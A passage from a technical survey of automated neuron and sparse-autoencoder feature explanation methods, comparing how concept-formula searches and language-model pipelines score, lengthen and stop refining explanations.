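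Mu and Andreas read the length-ten formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful ones divided as follows:

- 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as a list of bathroom fittings.
- 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated until one looks at the images. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which the list has no label.
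- 10 detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The water neuron shows that a restricting clause can be worth its length. The neuron contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole", so we would expect from its formula that blue water weakens that prediction. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a swimming-hole picture blue, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". An explanation that only mentioned water would have given them no reason to try this.

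Mu and Andreas also report that longer formulas make explanations more distinctive. With one concept per neuron, only 42% of the labels belonged to a single neuron, and fifteen neurons shared the label "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all were. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that neurons are specialised. The evidence is weak, because the list allows billions of three-concept formulas and the layer has only 512 neurons, so uniqueness would rise steeply even if the added concepts fitted only noise.

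### A language task where ten concepts are not enough

The same search gave a different result on a language model, where the IoU was still increasing past length 30. The model's task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were 2,000 common words and the parts of speech, each recorded separately for the two sentences, plus four levels of word overlap between them. The continued increase is unsurprising if a neuron responds to a topic and the list contains only words, because every synonym then takes up another place in the formula. Mu and Andreas partly avoided this with an operator called NEIGHBORS, which stands for the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

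Even so, formulas of five concepts were enough to expose several shortcuts. One neuron fires when the first sentence contains "man" and the second doesn't, and pushes the model towards "contradiction".

A high IoU did not guarantee a useful explanation. Neuron 473 scored 0.586, by far the highest of the four examples that Mu and Andreas show together, yet they marked its function "unclear". Its formula covers pairs whose first sentence contains a noun and whose second contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which is true of nearly every pair. When a formula covers almost everything, its IoU is roughly the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so a formula with hardly any content scores high for a neuron that fires on more than half of them.

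Length also changed how well the score predicted the model's accuracy. The image classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with high IoU, and this correlation grew stronger as formulas got longer (0.31 at length ten). In the language model, the correlation was negative (−0.60 at length three) and clearest when formulas were short. A neuron that a very short formula describes well is probably following a shortcut. When formulas can be long, more complicated neurons also score well, so a high score no longer identifies shortcuts.

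### INVERT and the price of a broad explanation

Bykov and colleagues' method, INVERT, also builds formulas by beam search but chooses them by AUC, which measures how reliably images that fit the formula activate the neuron more strongly than images that don't. This requires only a list of the concepts in each image, not their pixel locations. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they used 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories such as "truck".

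AUC barely penalises an explanation for being too narrow. If a neuron fires equally strongly on ten classes and the explanation names only one, the AUC is still 0.995. The other nine classes make up only 450 of the 49,950 images outside the named class, and about half of those 450 will outrank a typical image from the named class. Naming all ten classes would gain less than 0.005, and the gain disappears if the added classes activate the neuron a little less reliably than the best one. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they removed half of the correct labels.

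INVERT therefore lets the researcher set a minimum size for the concept, as a share of all images. A single ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images. A minimum of 0.2% rules out single classes, so the search has to join at least two or use a broader category. At 1%, even five separate classes joined by OR cover too few images.

Bykov and colleagues measured how formula length affects AUC for 50 random neurons from each of four networks (ResNet18, GoogleNet, EfficientNet B0 and ViT B 16). They kept three formulas at each step, tried lengths from one to five, and set the minimum size to 0, 0.2%, 0.5% or 1%. In all four networks, a single narrow class with no minimum size typically had the highest AUC, and adding concepts didn't improve it. When the search had to find a broad explanation, longer formulas raised the AUC, but not to the level of the single class. They call this the "simplicity-precision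 tradeoff".

One ResNet18 neuron shows how much breadth can cost when length stays the same. These are its explanations at three minimum sizes, and each contains three concepts:

| Explanation | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

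The last formula covers more than five times as many images as the top one, and its AUC is 0.137 lower. The number of concepts alone is not enough to tell how broad or specific an explanation is.

In another experiment, length seemed to have a large effect even without a minimum size. Bykov and colleagues used Mu and Andreas's list of concepts to explain neurons in two scene classifiers. The table gives the average score when INVERT searched for the highest AUC and when Mu and Andreas's method searched for the highest IoU.

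| Network and layer | AUC, 1 concept | AUC, 2 | AUC, 3 | IoU, 1 concept | IoU, 2 | IoU, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, layer 4 | 0.8959 | 0.9972 | 0.9977 | 0.0581 | 0.0756 | 0.0849 |
| ResNet18, layer 3 | 0.8834 | 0.9955 | 0.9966 | 0.0121 | 0.0185 | 0.0235 |
| DenseNet161, features | 0.8928 | 0.9958 | 0.9967 | 0.0364 | 0.0455 | 0.0497 |
| DenseNet161, dense block 4 | 0.9014 | 0.9961 | 0.9969 | 0.0150 | 0.0222 | 0.0361 |

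A second concept raises the AUC from about 0.9 to almost 1, and a third adds almost nothing. The second concept probably helps because images in this dataset carry many labels at once, so "A AND B" can narrow an explanation down to a handful of images, which is impossible with ImageNet's separate classes. A formula that covered only the image with the neuron's strongest activation would have an AUC of exactly 1. The extra concept appears to raise the score by making the explanation cover fewer images. In ResNet18's layer 4, the IoU of INVERT's own formulas fell from 0.0062 to 0.0021 when the second concept was added, which fits this reading.

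A longer formula can also raise one score while lowering the other. In the same layer, lengthening the IoU formulas from one concept to three raised their IoU from 0.058 to 0.085 but lowered their AUC from 0.837 to 0.818.

INVERT found the correct class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, where the right answer is known, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. But Network Dissection used rough pixel labels made from bounding boxes. The test also favours a score that tends to rank single narrow classes highest, because each output neuron is trained to detect one class.

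### A tolerance for each added concept

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* replaces logical formulas with weighted sums and penalizes each concept used. Part of the motivation is that the strongest activations account for little of a neuron's overall effect. When the researchers switched off neurons in ResNet-50 one at a time, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its influence on the network's performance. Even the top 10% accounted for less than a third. One neuron activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, so methods that use only the top images miss its response to the animals.

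The method divides the images into three parts and then builds the explanation for a neuron step by step:

1. On 70% of the images, it fits a regression that predicts the activation from all the concepts. A penalty drives most of the weights to zero.
2. It takes the ten concepts with the highest weights and tries adding each of them to the explanation. For each trial it refits the weights and measures the correlation between predicted and real activations on another 10% of the images.
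3. If the best candidate raises this correlation by more than the tolerance of 0.02, it joins the explanation. The method permanently drops every candidate that falls short of the tolerance.
4. The search stops when no candidate reaches the tolerance, or when the explanation has ten concepts.

The final score comes from the remaining 20% of images. Because the search drops candidates permanently, it will miss a concept that becomes useful only after another has joined the explanation.

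The tolerance is fixed at 0.02 per concept regardless of the list's size, whereas penalties derived from coding theory are usually larger when the concept is chosen from a longer list. The same tolerance produced explanations of very different lengths in different networks. The concepts in each image come from human labels in one version of the method and, in the other, from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. For comparison, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) gives each neuron a single label. The scores are simulation scores, computed with a second SigLIP model.

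| Network | Length, human labels | Score | Length, SigLIP | Score | Score of CLIP-Dissect's single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 4.37 | 0.292 | 4.68 | 0.377 | 0.187 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 4.70 | 0.339 | 4.25 | 0.437 | 0.221 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | 7.60 | 0.433 | 6.08 | 0.497 | 0.230 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 1.97 | 0.324 | 1.82 | 0.349 | 0.172 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | 1.53 | 0.188 | 1.51 | 0.218 | 0.055 |

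The linear explanations scored at least about twice as high as the single labels, except with human labels on the two ResNets. Length can't explain all of the improvement, because in ViT-B/16 the linear explanations averaged fewer than two concepts and still doubled the score. Much of it must come from fitting the full range of activations instead of the top images.

A short explanation doesn't mean that the neuron is simple. The researchers think many ViT neurons either detect one clear thing or can't be explained at all. The search stops early in both cases, in the second because no concept raises the correlation by 0.02. ResNet-50's lower layers also have short explanations with low scores. With human labels, explanations in layer 2 averaged 1.91 concepts and a score of 0.104, compared with 4.37 concepts and 0.292 in layer 4.

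*Linear Explanations* tested on ResNet-50 whether stopping at a tolerance works better than giving every neuron the same number of concepts. It skipped the search and took the four or five concepts with the highest regression weights.

| Rule | Length, human labels | Score | Length, SigLIP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.02 | 4.37 | 0.2924 | 4.68 | 0.3772 |
| Always four concepts | 4.00 | 0.2962 | 4.00 | 0.3548 |
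| Always five concepts | 5.00 | 0.3136 | 5.00 | 0.3767 |

With SigLIP, the tolerance matched the score of a fixed length of five while using about a third of a concept less per neuron. With human labels, it scored slightly lower than a fixed length of four, despite using more concepts. The researchers call the results mixed and keep the tolerance because it gives complex neurons longer explanations and simple neurons shorter ones, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy on average. The tolerance of 0.02 is also very close to the average gain from a fifth concept in this layer, which was 0.017 with human labels and 0.022 with SigLIP, so a slightly different value could change the lengths noticeably.

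### How often beam search misses the best formula

A poor score at a given length could mean that no good formula of that length exists or that the search missed one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* distinguishes these cases with an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU.

The algorithm gives each unfinished formula an upper and a lower estimate of the IoU it could reach by adding concepts up to the maximum length. It discards any formula whose upper estimate is below the highest lower estimate found so far. Because the upper estimate is never too low, the algorithm can't discard the best formula. With 1,198 overlapping concepts and a maximum length of three, it took about 1.6 hours per neuron, roughly the same as plain beam search. The researchers estimate that trying every formula would take 400 million hours.

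This works only because the length has a limit. The researchers point out that with unlimited concepts, the best reachable IoU would approach 1, and the upper estimates would no longer rule anything out. For the same reason, a high IoU means little without knowing how many concepts it took. The researchers justify the limit by saying that long explanations don't help users, and they describe three to ten concepts as typical. They also limit length because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with it.

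On a dataset in which several concepts can apply to the same pixel, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. Using the best formula raised those neurons' average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet161. In Bykov and colleagues' results, a third concept added about 0.009 for ResNet18 and 0.004 for DenseNet161's features layer, roughly twice the gain from finding the best formula.

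However, the mistakes follow a pattern. Most of the formulas that beam search missed contained different concepts from the formulas it returned, and they often used AND or AND NOT. Beam search drops a formula that looks weak at one step, even if the next concept would have made it the best, and can't return to it later. It is therefore more likely to miss explanations that describe when a neuron does *not* fire.

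Beam search and the optimal algorithm sometimes choose the same concepts but combine them differently. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", at 0.040. In another case, the two formulas had the same length and IoU but different meanings. Beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The beam-search version implies that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms to support that claim.

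### A better list instead of a longer formula

The explanation of the vertical-rails neuron took three concepts only because the list had no entry for rails. In these methods, an explanation's length depends as much on how well the list suits the neuron as on how complicated the neuron is.

Using INVERT, Bykov and colleagues first labelled a neuron in ResNet18 "African chameleon". They knew that networks trained on ImageNet often react to Chinese watermarks, so they added images with watermarks and two new concepts, Chinese text and Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The new label was as short as the old one, but it was probably right. With the old list of concepts, a longer formula could only have added more animals and objects that happen to appear near watermarks.

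Oikarinen and Weng tested how the concept list affects labels for output neurons, whose correct class is known. With every list, CLIP-Dissect gave each neuron one label. They then scored how similar the label's meaning was to the class name, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common English words, 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. It was 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves.

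A larger list of concepts can score lower than a smaller one. In *Linear Explanations*, a list of 8,438 concepts that included class names and common nouns scored 0.377 for ResNet-50. A list of 20,000 common words scored 0.356, and the 1,000 class names alone scored 0.338. The researchers suspect that the 20,000 words are noisier and lack some of the precise names.

### When a neuron should have no label

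All these searches return the best explanation they find, even if it is a poor one. Network Dissection therefore accepts a label only if its IoU is above 0.04, but a fixed cut-off becomes easier to pass as formulas get longer. In DenseNet161's features layer, the average IoU was 0.036 with one concept and 0.046 with two, so a second concept moves a typical explanation from rejected to accepted without any change in the neuron.

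CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to estimate how well each word on the list fits each image. It has no pixel labels, so it can't compute an IoU. Instead, it measures the similarity between a neuron and a word t as log p(t | B) − λ log p(t), where B is the set of images that activate the neuron most strongly. In the version that Oikarinen and Weng preferred, images can belong to B to different degrees. The second term penalizes words that would fit almost any image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

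The word with the highest similarity becomes the label, so every neuron gets one. When the researchers evaluated 500 randomly chosen neurons, only 65.5% of the labels on average were a good match. They therefore also use the similarity to decide whether a neuron is interpretable. If even the best word's similarity is below a cut-off, the neuron has no accepted label.

A neuron can fail this test because it has no describable function, because the list lacks the right word, or because it needs two words. A longer explanation would help only in the last case, and CLIP-Dissect can also combine concepts. But a pipeline that tries longer explanations before leaving a neuron unexplained needs a stricter cut-off for them. Extra attempts raise the best score by chance, as PRISM's test with descriptions from random neurons showed. One way to set the cut-off would be to run the same search on shuffled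 activations, where there is nothing to explain, and measure the best score at each length.

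## How do pipelines search for free-text explanations, and when do they stop?

A search over a fixed list of concepts can score every candidate at each step. Free text has no such list, so a pipeline can score only the explanations that a language model happens to propose. Most pipelines run some version of this loop:

```
drafts = explainer(activating examples)
repeat:
    for each draft:
        pick test inputs, or write new ones from the draft
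        score = agreement between the draft and the real activations
    best = highest-scoring draft so far
    if best is good enough, or scores have stopped rising,
       or the budget is spent:
        return best
    drafts = explainer(best, inputs on which it failed)
```

Pipelines can use a score to rank draft explanations, decide when to stop searching, or supply training data for the explainer. Ranking only requires the score to order drafts for the same neuron correctly. Stopping requires the score's level to reflect how good a draft is, or the size of its changes to reflect how much the drafts are improving. Training is the most demanding use because any bias in the score carries over into every explanation the explainer writes, including those that nobody scores.

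### Picking the best of many drafts

The simplest version goes through the loop once, with many drafts. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Transluce, used it to explain all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These neurons can take negative as well as positive values, so each gets two explanations, one for each sign.

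The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, writes k drafts. To make the drafts differ, the pipeline changes the worked example in the prompt and varies the number of activating texts between 10 and 20. A scorer then uses each draft to predict activations on 25 held-out texts, 20 with the strongest activations and five random ones. The pipeline keeps the draft with the highest simulation score, a method called best-of-k selection.

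One draft is often not enough. For example, the five drafts for neuron 8883 in layer 31 scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The lowest-scoring draft was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The highest-scoring was a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". OpenAI's 2023 prompt included an instruction not to list words, but a list was by far the best description in this sample for this neuron, which responds to a letter pattern.

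Scoring k drafts for every neuron would be slow with a large prompted model, so the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a small scorer. Good training data would pair texts with accurate explanations, which the team lacked, so they trained in two stages. They trained the first scorer on randomly chosen drafts, used it to find the best draft for each of 2,000 new neurons, and trained the second scorer on those best drafts.

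The average score of the best draft rises quickly over the first few samples and then more slowly. Choi and colleagues fitted a power law to the averages for up to 25 drafts, and it predicted the averages for 26 to 50 well. More sampling therefore still helps at 50 drafts, but each additional draft adds less.

Distillation reduces the number of samples needed. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write the best of 50 sampled explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. With 50 samples, the fine-tuned explainer reached a score that they estimate the original would need 150 samples to match. For the public database, they sampled 25 explanations per neuron from the fine-tuned explainer and kept the best. They then trained an explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B on the best explanations for 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher, but the gain was much smaller than from the first distillation.

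The whole database cost about $0.046 per neuron. The explainer produced 595 million output tokens. If that covers 25 drafts for each sign of each neuron, the average draft was about 26 tokens long, so best-of-k did not lead to very long explanations here. But the selection step does not account for length. If longer drafts tend to score higher with this scorer, they will be selected more often, and distillation will train the next explainer to write longer explanations.

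The team also compared the winning explanations with a human expert's explanations for 100 neurons. On held-out test texts, the automatic explanations averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The expert, one of the paper's authors, could revise each explanation to raise its score, but wrote only about three per neuron, while the pipeline produced 25. The scorer had also been trained on explanations written by a similar explainer. With a 70B scorer that lacked this training, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.38 for the automatic explanations and 0.34 for the human ones.

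The expert's longer explanations did not always score higher. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, the expert's 16-word explanation listed seven kinds of related terms and scored 0.74, while the pipeline's 11-word explanation gave three examples and scored 0.83.

Choi and colleagues warn that a trained scorer can learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would make. An explanation could then score higher while becoming less useful to people. They also rescored 100 explanations on new texts to check whether the winning explanations had scored well by luck, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

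### Revising against counterexamples

Best-of-k can select only from its existing drafts, which are all based on texts that activate the neuron. If every draft is too broad, the explanation it selects will also be too broad.

Bills and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023. Leo Gao, a member of the team, found a neuron for "don't stop" and was the first to notice that the explanations were overly broad. An explainer given only strongly activating excerpts gets no examples of "stop" where the neuron stays silent, so it lacks evidence that the preceding word matters. A counterexample, which is a text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron, provides that evidence, and the explainer can revise its draft to exclude it.

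Revising an explanation to rule out a counterexample usually means adding a condition, which tends to make the explanation longer. But the added condition rarely improves the score on random negatives, so a pipeline that scores on them may discard a correct revision. Later methods often avoid this by writing test texts from the explanation and using the same texts both to revise it and to score it.

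### A fixed number of rounds

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) explains single neurons in image models. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes labels, and an image generator draws what the labels describe. The search stops after a set number of rounds, which is the simplest stopping rule.

The search starts from a scoreboard of ten labels. Five are the ImageNet classes that activate the neuron most strongly, and five are random classes. In each round:

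1. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label.
2. The generator draws five pictures from a prompt of the form "a realistic photo of a ...", with varied angles and lighting.
3. The neuron's average activation on the five pictures becomes the label's score, and the label joins the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more label that generalises the top three. The highest-scoring label on the board is the explanation.

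Zaigrajew and colleagues chose average activation over AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum early. Once several labels score close to 1, the scores no longer guide the language model toward a better one. Average activation can keep rising, but it doesn't measure whether a label leaves out other things that activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron averages 10 on pictures of strawberries and 8 on pictures of cherries. "Strawberry" scores 10, while "strawberry or cherry" scores about 9 if the generator draws both equally often. The longer label scores lower because it adds a second trigger, since the score has no penalty for length itself.

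The final summary step is meant to correct labels that are too narrow, but the pipeline uses its label only if it gets the best result on the same score. For one neuron, the search produced "weightlifting" and the summary step produced "table-based exercise". Zaigrajew and colleagues thought the summary captured the broader concept, but it scored lower, so the pipeline kept "weightlifting".

On CoSy, a benchmark that also generates pictures from labels, LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95 across six models, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. LINE and the benchmark used the same image generator. When the team gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The team also measured correlation with activations on real images, and LINE came first on four of the six models and second on the other two.

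Much of this lead comes from the labels on the first scoreboard, not from the rounds of revision. For about 75% of neurons, the winning label was an ImageNet class already on that scoreboard, and the language model proposed the winner for the other 25%. When the team doubled the limit to 20 rounds, scores rose quickly until round five or six and steadily until about round 15, then barely at all. A limit of ten therefore stops some searches too early. Computing time is a reason to keep the limit low, since image generation takes up 88% of it.

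### SAGE: accept, reject, refine or retest

An agent, in this literature, is a language model that chooses its own next test instead of following a fixed sequence. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built one for sparse autoencoder features. GPT-5 plays all the parts. It reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should *not* activate the feature. For each hypothesis it writes a test text, and the pipeline measures the feature's activation on it. GPT-5 then does one of four things:

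- It accepts the hypothesis if the activation matches the prediction.
- It rejects the hypothesis if repeated tests fail.
- It refines the hypothesis if the match is partial, and writes a new test.
- It keeps the hypothesis but writes a different test if the result contradicts the prediction. The paper calls this "refute".

Testing ends when every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or when the turns run out. A reviewer prompt can then trigger further tests, but after three reviews the pipeline must write its conclusion, which combines all the accepted hypotheses into one explanation. GPT-5 judges when to stop by reading the activations rather than by using a numerical score.

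Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with those from Neuronpedia's pipeline, also written by GPT-5, for ten features in each of 12 layers across three models. They measured generative accuracy, a form of generation scoring in which a sentence counts only if it pushes the feature past half its highest known activation. Averaged over the layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. The simulation scores were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.64. SAGE tests its hypotheses by writing texts from them, so its advantage is larger on the measure that more closely resembles its own search.

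For one feature of the model Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's explanation covered negative contractions with "n't" in general. SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". This correction improves accuracy without adding length. But SAGE's explanation also includes remarks about punctuation, line breaks, "moderate activations" and "occasional spillover". Several other SAGE explanations report negative test results. One notes that ordinary uses of the word "lock" don't activate a feature for locks in computer code. Such notes can help readers who would otherwise expect the feature to fire, but comments on activation strength mostly read like an experiment log.

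The printed prompts ask for specific and testable hypotheses but set no length limit. Starting with more hypotheses improved the simulation score only slightly, from 0.648 with 5 initial hypotheses to 0.664 with 10 and 0.667 with 15. Han and colleagues say the additional ones were often redundant.

### FeatureExplainer: a tolerance measured in ranks

SAGE leaves the decision to stop to a language model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, wrote down explicit conditions instead. Their agent, FeatureExplainer, works mostly on sparse autoencoder features, and they also tried it on 14 neurons. For each hypothesis it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It then computes seven measures:

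- versions of the detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding scores
- a language model's rating of how well the hypothesis fits the top activating texts
- a significance test for the difference in activation between the two sets of texts
- the size of that difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d)

The agent ranks all hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks, so the best possible average is 1. It then writes a revision based on the weakest measures. The search has converged and stops when the top hypothesis stays the same in consecutive rounds, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new negative texts reveal no further counterexamples. Otherwise it continues until it reaches a set limit, which was four rounds of revision in the main experiment.

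The 0.5 is a tolerance, like the 0.02 that each concept must add to the correlation in *Linear Explanations*, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in accuracy. Moving up one rank can mean a detection score of 1.00 instead of 0.89, or an embedding score of 0.59 instead of 0.58. A rank also depends on the other hypotheses, so the same explanation can change rank when a new one is added.

The reported gains from revision are weaker than they look. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked up to four revised explanations against a single one-shot original. A revised one ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If there were four revisions and all five explanations were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time.

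By that standard, Gemini's revisions were no better than its first attempts. Claude's result came from only 60 features and could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini's original explanation won 37% of the time, nearly twice the share expected by chance, so its typical revision was worse than the original. The results also give little support to the claim that most improvement comes in the first one or two rounds. Claude's fourth revision won most often, and GPT-4o mini's first revision won least often.

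Revision can still fix individual explanations. One feature's original explanation was about knowledge and understanding, especially of technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the texts were in informal French, and the detection score rose from 0.89 to 1.00, probably because of the word "French".

The longest of the four, a 23-word revision, then ranked first, with an average rank of 1.92. An 18-word revision with nearly the same meaning came second, at 2.28. Both had perfect detection scores, so they would have tied without the fuzzing measure. This version of fuzzing highlights one or two *random* tokens in an activating text and counts a success if a language model labels them as the cause of the activation. The longer revision therefore won on a measure that rewards vagueness, since an explanation broad enough to cover almost any word of informal French will pass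 the test and a precise one should fail it most of the time.

Longer revisions can also rank below the original explanation. For one feature that seemed to have several meanings, "Coding snippets and equations" ranked first and the original seven-word explanation ranked second. The revisions, which added compound words, hyphenated forms and Spanish morphology, ranked below both. The agent flagged the feature as polysemantic and reported the competing explanations.

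The loop takes 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with one call and 727 tokens for a one-shot explanation. It still costs only $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the refinement isn't guaranteed to improve steadily.

### A dual-end agent with pass marks

*From Input to Output* ends the search when an explanation meets fixed score thresholds. Its agent, DAFI, writes three descriptions of each sparse autoencoder feature: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. It tests each description separately and revises only those that fail.

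To test the description of what activates the feature, a language model writes texts that fit the description and similar texts that fall just outside it. At least 80% of the fitting texts must activate the feature, and at least 80% of the others must not. Judging from the reported averages, there appear to be five texts of each kind, so a pass would allow one mistake in each group. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The output description needs a score of at least 0.5 for matching the words that the feature promotes, and the description of the connection needs 4 out of 5 from a language-model judge.

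The agent stops when everything passes, when a revision brings no progress and no other kind of repair is left to try, or after ten rounds. It returns the best complete set of descriptions from any round.

Across 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, the agent ran for an average of 2.92 rounds. It ran for at most two rounds on 145 features and reached the limit of ten on only eight. The share of features that passed every test rose from 8% to 80%. The other 50 features never passed every test. At most eight of those failed searches reached the round limit, so the rule about lack of progress must have ended at least 42 of them.

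The table compares each feature's first descriptions with the ones the agent finally chose. The first row uses the lower of the percentages for the activating texts and the nearby texts.

| Score | Improved | Unchanged | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates the feature | 35.2% | 64.4% | 0.4% |
| What the feature promotes | 69.6% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| How the two are connected | 55.2% | 38.4% | 6.4% |

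So for nearly two-thirds of the features, the search did not improve the score for the description of what activates them, which is the part that corresponds to an ordinary explanation. Much of the rise from 8% to 80% comes from the output descriptions, whose average score started at 0.33, well below the pass mark. The numbers in the last column are low partly because the agent keeps the best round according to these same scores.

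The prompt requires a "concise hypothesis with explicit exclusions", but these requirements conflict because each exclusion adds words. The agent also adds exclusions as its standard fix when too many of the nearby texts activate the feature. This is odd because the paper defines those texts as outside the explanation, so if they activate the feature, the explanation covers too little, and the direct remedy would be to widen it. An exclusion might raise the score anyway by making nearby texts easy for the language model to write. If the explanation says "not the noun", the model will probably write texts with the noun, on which the agent may already have found the feature to be inactive. The score would then rise even though the explanation predicts other texts no better.

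On 100 features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. DAFI uses about as many tokens as SAGE and also produces the other two descriptions. But the comparison favours DAFI because DAFI, unlike SAGE, selects its explanations by this score.

The agent also saves successful repairs as written "skills" for later features. After it had worked through 120 features, the pass rate on 50 new ones rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42. Scores therefore influence later explanations as well as the choice among current ones, although the underlying model doesn't change.

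### Training the explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the explainer model itself, training it to put a feature into words without reading activating texts. Instead, the researchers insert the feature's vector directly into the explainer's internal activity, scaled to the size of the activity already there.

The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's existing explanations. Then the researchers turn activations into preference data, which are pairs of a better and a worse answer:

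1. The explainer writes several candidate explanations for a feature it hasn't seen.
2. Another model writes a set of texts from each candidate.
3. The candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
4. The researchers drop the feature if even the best candidate scores too low, or if the candidates all score about the same.
5. The best candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the strongest candidate that trails it by at least a set margin.

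Suppose four candidates score 30, 28, 20 and 4, and the margin is 25%. The candidate at 28 is too close to the best, at 30, so the one at 20 becomes the rejected answer. The explainer learns more from this pair than from one with an obvious failure, such as the candidate at 4, and the margin excludes pairs whose scores barely differ.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred explanation w and a rejected explanation l, it minimises

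loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where π is the probability that the explainer gives an explanation, π₀ is the probability before this round of training, β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l. After one round, the researchers use the improved explainer to write new candidates, build new pairs and train it again. Neither the activation score nor the loss has a separate term for length.

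Over six layers in three models, the trained explainer averaged 48.6% generative accuracy, compared with 27.4% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 43.0% for explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on activations made its explanations better than the ones it had first imitated. The measure again resembles the training score, since both depend on writing texts that activate the feature.

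Two examples in the paper show explanations growing at each stage of training:

| Feature | After imitation | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships (Llama 3.1 8B) | 7 words, accuracy 0.0 | 14 words, 0.8 | 17 words, 1.0 |
| HTML tags (Gemma 2 9B) | 5 words, 0.0 | 10 words, 0.0 | 14 words, 1.0 |

The first explanation of the ships feature was "references to naval ships and their specifications". The last was about shipbuilding and commissioning, the Royal Navy, and ships' cancellation and fate. These examples were chosen to illustrate improvement, so they don't show how much longer explanations become on average. But the score does give the explainer a reason to add detail. Only the highest activation counts, so a candidate explanation can include several guesses and be scored on the one that works. Including the exact words that activate the feature also helps,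 because the model writing the test texts will copy them.

One feature responds to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia's 11-word explanation mentioned web development and programming, and a text written from it produced no activation. SAEExplainer's 30-word explanation named a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A text that repeated nearly all these names produced an activation of 135.5, above the feature's previous recorded high of 80.6. The longer explanation is far better, but this test doesn't show which names were necessary, or whether "the Dart programming language" would have been enough.

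### Where length enters the search

| Method | Explains | Score used in the search | Stops when | Limit on length | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Neurons | Simulation score from a trained scorer | It has scored all k drafts (25 for the database) | None in the selection | 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues (LINE) | Vision neurons | Average activation on five generated pictures | Ten rounds and a summary step are over | The label must fit into a picture prompt | AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect |
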